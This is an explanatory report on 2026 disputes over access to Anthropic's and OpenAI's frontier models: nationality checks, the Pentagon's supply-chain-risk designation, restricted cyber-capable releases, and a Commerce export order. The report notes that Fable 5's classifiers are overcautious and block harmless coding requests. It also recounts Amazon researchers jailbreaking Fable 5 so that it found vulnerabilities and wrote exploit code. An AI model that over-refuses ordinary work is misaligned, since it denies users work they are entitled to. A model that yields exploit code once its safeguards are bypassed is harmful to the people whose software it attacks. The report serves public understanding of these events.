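In October 2026, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts immediately after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected the complaints, including one from a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and others from Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published rules do not bar Russian citizens, and nobody has shown that nationality caused the suspensions, according to Tech Times UK's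 *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

The bans may have had a cause other than the passports. If Anthropic asks for documents mainly from accounts it has already flagged, the people who complained were probably under suspicion before they showed a passport. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page also listed creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, and a Russian living abroad may well have opened an account while still in Russia. But if Anthropic was using the passports as evidence of a link to Russia, it was wrongly excluding people who had left. The users can't tell which happened, because Anthropic did not publicly answer the complaints.

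### Why business accounts are harder

A consumer account may have only one user, but a company signs a single contract and then gives the model to thousands of employees, contractors and affiliates whose nationalities the lab doesn't know. Anthropic can ask an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and for an ID document from the person who completes the check. Huxiu reported that OpenAI requires an identity document from organisations that use its API and lets each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to open accounts in bulk for resale, but the check gives OpenAI no information about the organisation's other employees.

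The lab could ask the company to check its own staff. An employer usually knows who is a citizen and who is on a visa, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to work out which foreign nationals could access the restricted models. The lab would then depend on records it cannot see, and the employer would have to treat employees differently by nationality, which could expose it to discrimination claims.

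Checking nationality is even harder when requests come from software. Many come from agents, programs that use the model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, or from tools that call the model in the background. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is present to prove their identity. The responsible person could be the engineer who wrote the agent, the manager who scheduled it or the analyst who reads the results, and they may have three different nationalities. A company may not even know it is using a restricted model if a supplier's product automatically switches to the latest version of the model.

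When a customer buys through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company holds the account, billing details and much of the information a lab would need for any of these tests. The lab has to get the cloud company to apply the same rule at the same time and in the same way. Vetting each customer in advance is more practical for a small programme, and Anthropic verifies every applicant to its scheme for security organisations, according to Avis.

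### Example: a US bank with engineers in India

Suppose an American-owned bank gives 1,000 employees access to a model. The users in New York are 600 US citizens and 100 foreign nationals on work visas. The users in India are 280 Indian engineers and 20 US citizens on assignment. The bank pays for the model from New York.

If the government forbade use from foreign locations, the 700 people in New York would keep access. If it instead forbade use by foreign nationals, the 620 US citizens would keep access, including the 20 in India. The table applies if each employee connects from a local network and the citizenship check is accurate.

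| Test | Employees it admits | Errors under a rule against foreign locations | Errors under a rule against foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supported-country list | All 1,000, since it includes India | Admits 300 people in India | Admits 380 foreign nationals |
| Network location in the United States | 700 in New York | None | Admits 100 foreign nationals in New York, refuses 20 Americans in India |
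| US payment address | All 1,000 | Admits 300 people in India | Admits 380 foreign nationals |
| US ownership | All 1,000 | Admits 300 people in India | Admits 380 foreign nationals |
| US citizenship | 620 US citizens | Admits 20 Americans in India, refuses 100 foreign nationals in New York | None |

The payment and ownership tests are useless here because they check the bank, and both rules are about its employees. Testing by network location makes no errors under the first rule and 120 under the second, while the opposite is true of testing by citizenship. A lab that had spent years improving its location tests would therefore be badly prepared for an order about nationality.

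In practice the results would be worse. If the bank sends its Indian office's traffic through New York for security, the network test admits all 1,000 people. If the rule exempts permanent residents and 40 of the foreign nationals in New York qualify, a passport check wrongly refuses those 40. And if an engineer in India schedules an agent to run overnight on a server in New York, the connection passes the network test as American, and there is no user present whose citizenship can be checked.

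The lab could switch the model off for the whole bank to avoid admitting anyone the rule excludes. Under the nationality rule, excluding 380 people this way would also cut off 620 who are allowed to use the model. Anthropic made the same choice for all its customers in June.

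## Military contracts and selective release, early 2026

Even when a lab knows who a customer is, the two can disagree about what the customer may do with the model. Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed about this in February 2026, and the Department barred Claude from its systems. Between April and June, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide who should get models that were unusually good at finding software flaws.

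### Two uses Anthropic refused

The Department of War began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A contract can't include both that wording and Anthropic's prohibitions, because the wording removes every limit that the law doesn't impose.

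Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would stop using Claude and penalise Anthropic further under national security powers, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Amodei refused on February 26.

Even as it refused, Anthropic accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It defended its limits on the grounds that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values and others are beyond what the technology can do safely. Amodei wrote that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2026) reported. The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, but those improvements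 would make mass surveillance easier.

The buyer's case is that armed forces can't plan around a supplier's veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that operations become uncertain when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic enforced its limits through safeguards in the model as well as through the contract. The safeguards are harder to plan around than a contract clause, which a military lawyer can read before an operation, because nobody can be sure in advance which requests a model will refuse.

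The supplier's case is that companies normally choose what they sell and on what terms, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. What counts as lawful can also change, because Congress can change the law and the government can reinterpret it. A lab that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees to some uses that nobody has yet described.

More than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Gemini. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

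### The ban and the contractors

The Department could have bought from another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the measures the government took instead. On February 27, Hegseth announced on X that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Between them, President Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

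Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by about September 2. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out that it was contradictory for the Department to want it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use the same model.

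The scope of the ban mattered more to contractors than its date. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to write software for both airliners and fighters. If the ban covers only work on defence contracts, as MeriTalk described the label in April, the company must stop using Claude for the fighters. If it covers any business with Anthropic, the company must stop using Claude altogether. Even the narrower ban requires the company to know everywhere it uses Claude, including inside tools it buys from others, and to keep its military and civilian engineers on different software.

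Dropping Claude entirely is simpler and safer for such a company, so a narrow ban can have some of the effect of a broad one. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping it, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Its Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), so most of the possible loss was in business with other customers.

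### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington on March 9 because the Department had relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March but left the Department free to choose other suppliers. On August 27 she ruled the designation unlawful. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon had also kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

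The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and on April 8 refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war. The ban therefore survived Lin's ruling in August, and Undersecretary of War Emil Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

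On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the Act.

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Lin held that neither the Constitution nor the statute before her allowed sweeping penalties for Anthropic's criticism, while the Washington majority found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit. The judges also seem to have disagreed about what a supply chain risk is. Openly refusing to permit two uses is very different from secret sabotage, but it can leave a military user equally unable to rely on the product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision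 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The petition was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December with one designation struck down and the other still barring Claude from the Department's systems and its contractors' defence work.

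With the Commerce Department's June order, the government had restricted Anthropic in two ways. Axios noted in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that one department now considered the company's models too dangerous for the government to use, while another considered them too dangerous for foreigners.

### Project Glasswing

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, some other US agencies were getting early access to Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. RTTNews reported that they were among the first 50 or so organisations to get it. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and declined to sell it to the public.

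Anthropic withheld the model because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering and often worked out how to exploit them.

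Anyone with access to Claude Mythos could use it to attack software or to defend it. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before other companies released similar models, so it limited access to organisations whose software many others depend on. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On the day of the launch, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

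Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, all of them American: Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation, one bank, JPMorganChase, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Some of these may have been foreign, but the public list included no foreign bank, government or agency. The UK government's AI Security Institute did test Mythos Preview, and reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

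On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, but again did not name them. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But ENISA then had to wait for the next model, Mythos 5. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* listed Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the other organizations reported to have joined.

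Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it might affect more than 100 million people. Partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk favours large software vendors and large countries. Estonia's electricity grid serves fewer than 1.5 million people, but an attack on it could affect the whole country.

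Organisations that wanted to join had no public criteria to meet. They spent two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios also noted that selective access let both labs earn money from capabilities they considered too dangerous to sell openly.

### What Mythos Preview found

On May 22, Anthropic reported in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check most of them, because publishing the details before a fix exists would help attackers.

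The results for open-source software are more informative, because independent security firms checked some of them. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. This assumes that the reviewed reports were typical, which would not be true if reviewers had started with the most convincing ones.

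Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14 percent. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some patches that maintainers made quietly. But several maintainers said they had no capacity to spare, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI already had a more open programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had introduced in February 2026. On April 14, a week after the Glasswing launch, it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected a hand-picked list. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically.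 Willison (2026) described how individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which Persona processed. Verifying someone's identity gives little evidence of what they intend to do.

On May 7 OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it first offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI now had three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised test attacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with a known flaw in widely used web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the code but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server.

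OpenAI required stronger account security from individuals with the most permissive access, so that someone with a stolen password could not use that access. It also warned that customers might not be able to combine such access with zero data retention, which means the lab keeps no record of their requests. OpenAI named partners including Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, but did not say how many members were in each country.

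OpenAI published less evidence than Anthropic that its restricted model helped. It reported that its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws, but that product didn't depend on GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said early users of the Cyber model had confirmed high-severity vulnerabilities, and it promised details later. The refusal examples show that the model is more permissive, but they don't show whether defenders fix more flaws with it.

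### How many defenders to admit

Anthropic withheld the whole model, while OpenAI sold its model to everyone but restricted the use of some of its abilities. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reported that it performed roughly on par with Mythos in cyberattack benchmarks. If both are right, the public already had a model with abilities close to those of Mythos in May, and OpenAI's safeguards kept people from using them to attack.

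The labs disagreed about whether such safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release its current models broadly. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos, yet on June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it probably hadn't solved that problem in a week. Fable 5's classifiers gave up some precision by being overcautious, and the requests they blocked went to an older model.

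A small group is easier to protect. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one among n organisations is

1 − 0.999^n

This comes to about 5 percent for 50 organisations, 18 percent for 200 and over 99 percent for 5,000. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but a lab with thousands of members should expect some misuse and must be able to detect it and cut off the user. This is why account security and data retention matter so much in OpenAI's design. Limiting access to a small group doesn't guarantee security either. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor, when Anthropic had only about 50 partners.

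Limiting release to a small group leaves most defenders without access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, its roughly 200 partners in June made up at most 0.1 percent. The percentage understates the benefit, since a fix in a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. But a safer browser doesn't fix a hospital's own badly written software, or a foreign bank's systems if no partner maintains them.

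Whether more members would have meant more fixes depends on who owns the code. Volunteer maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle, so giving the model to another thousand people who scan their projects might have made things worse. Companies can fix their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This is a good reason to admit many organisations to work on systems they control, as OpenAI does.

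Another reason for wider access was that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders still waiting for admission by then would have had no head start.

Anthropic did widen access on August 21, when it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns findings and suggested patches but doesn't let users instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access. With this product, a hospital could benefit from the model without Anthropic having to trust everyone who works there.

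On October 6 Anthropic opened a three-tier application scheme that closely resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers the lowest tier, for defensive work, to individuals as well as organisations, and aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks. These organisations must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, run background checks on staff, and admit no more than 75 users. In December the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted users.

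The top tier covers test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows each organisation at most 25 users. Anthropic and the US government review every application together, and the government also gained a say in who could use OpenAI's models. A European grid operator that wants top-tier access to test its own defences therefore has to satisfy both Anthropic and a foreign government.

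## The export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

A week after expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. It launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

### One model in two forms

Anyone could use Fable 5. Its safety classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity block, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, such as the Glasswing partners.

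Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because, with those subjects blocked, Opus 4.8 was in effect answering the questions. On other subjects, customers got nearly the full model, and more than 95 percent of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8.

This design let Anthropic sell its best model without first removing the skills that made it dangerous, so someone who got past the safeguards might still reach them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for it to catch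 attackers before they succeeded.

US officials knew the launch was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about it several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The second claim is stronger, because no law required approval and an official who raised no objection had not necessarily approved the release.

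Some officials had already lost confidence in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

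### June 11 and 12

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. At their suggestion, he raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's best models, according to Herrera and Nolan.

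Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. One source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides' accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic did not agree to one.

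On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause "releasing" the models. According to fuller accounts that followed, the request came on June 12, three days after both models came out, although the official's wording could mean that the administration asked Anthropic to hold the launch.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off.

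### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model to any place outside the United States, or to any foreign person anywhere. He did not order a shutdown, but blocking foreign connections would not have been enough to comply. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time.

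The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might at least have arranged checks with its larger customers. It could not even keep the models freely available to its own staff, because some of them are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

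Switching both models off for everyone was the only response that carried no risk of violating the order. Some lawyers doubt that the order covered chatbots at all, so Anthropic could have read it more narrowly, but a wrong guess could have led to prosecution. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American customers lost the models too, which gave them a reason to complain to their own government.

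Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The order made no exception for allies, and President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for one, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* noted that while Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, had the highest score of any available model on at least one test of long tasks.

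### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made the government's case on X. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had acted reluctantly and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

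Anthropic thought the finding was minor. On the night of the order, it said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few simple, known flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic then spent two weeks examining Amazon's report with the government, Amazon and others, and tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

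These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they could not already get. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but at least one outsider who had seen the report agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, received the report from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though probably few of them had read the report.

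The tests are weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic's answer depends on how it drew the line between allowed and blocked requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, which Fable 5 should always refuse.
- High-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also need but which Fable 5 should block until Anthropic can better identify them.
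- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 blocks many of these as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which it should allow.

A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only the safety margin. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unblock one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one would unblock many.

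Anthropic judged the risk by what the jailbreak had produced, while the officials judged it by what the model could do if its safeguards failed more badly. One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. If the officials were right to judge the risk this way, it matters little that Haiku 4.5 could match one result, because a worse failure of Haiku 4.5's safeguards would not give anyone Mythos 5's skills. But the officials would still have needed some evidence that a worse failure was likely, and they published none.

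Anthropic also warned that applying this standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It suspects that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so any model could be recalled if one narrow failure is enough. The officials meant to apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above, which partly addressed this concern. In June this exempted most of the industry, but it would cover other labs as their models improved. The threshold was also debatable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber already seemed close to it.

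Officials also gave other reasons for the order. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could retrain a classifier in response to Amazon's report, but that would not have met this concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but could not establish which group or how. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order, which would have left the company little chance to address it.

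People also disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied it and said the jailbreak should be easy to resolve, but Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. On the other hand, Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to sell. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

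### Is using a hosted model an export?

On June 16, Bloomberg published the order, which the government had not made public. It is an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one this broadly.

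Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses he feared. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but the firm found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

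The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they said the Act required, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

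Even if both provisions were available, they apply only to exports and transfers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because whoever has them can run the model. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign employees.
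- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.
- **Access to the model.** This is what Anthropic understood the order to cover. It is also the hardest to fit into the regulations.

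BIS's past advice counts against treating access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

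Commerce could argue that giving a foreign lab access to a model amounts to giving it the technology, because the lab can copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic has helped this argument by repeatedly warning that Chinese labs do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of a laborious reconstruction doesn't turn access into a release. The comparison is persuasive, but no court had yet considered it for a language model.

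Legal opinion seems to have grown more skeptical after the letter became public. On June 15 Rozenshtein called the authority plausible but doubted that it covered remote use. The next day Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and raised free-speech questions, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

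Legion LegalTech, a US customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, brought the legal challenge. It sued on June 23 and told the court that the shutdown threatened its existence, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated. Even a lab with a strong legal argument may choose that course, because testing the argument in court means either disobeying the order under threat of prosecution or leaving the model off while a judge decides.

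### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, when he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 organisations, all of them US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

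Mythos 5, the form with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. Its safety depended less on safeguards because it had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to anyone. The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of every organisation on the list. Nobody had to check each user's nationality, because the government had approved the employer. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait.

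Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the answer might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and pass them to Opus 4.8.

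The 99 percent figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model can still find the vulnerabilities, and that a filter for one technique does not stop techniques not yet discovered. Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks and relied on other defences, such as monitoring, to limit the damage. The new classifier addressed Amazon's report, but not the officials' underlying concern about what the model could do.

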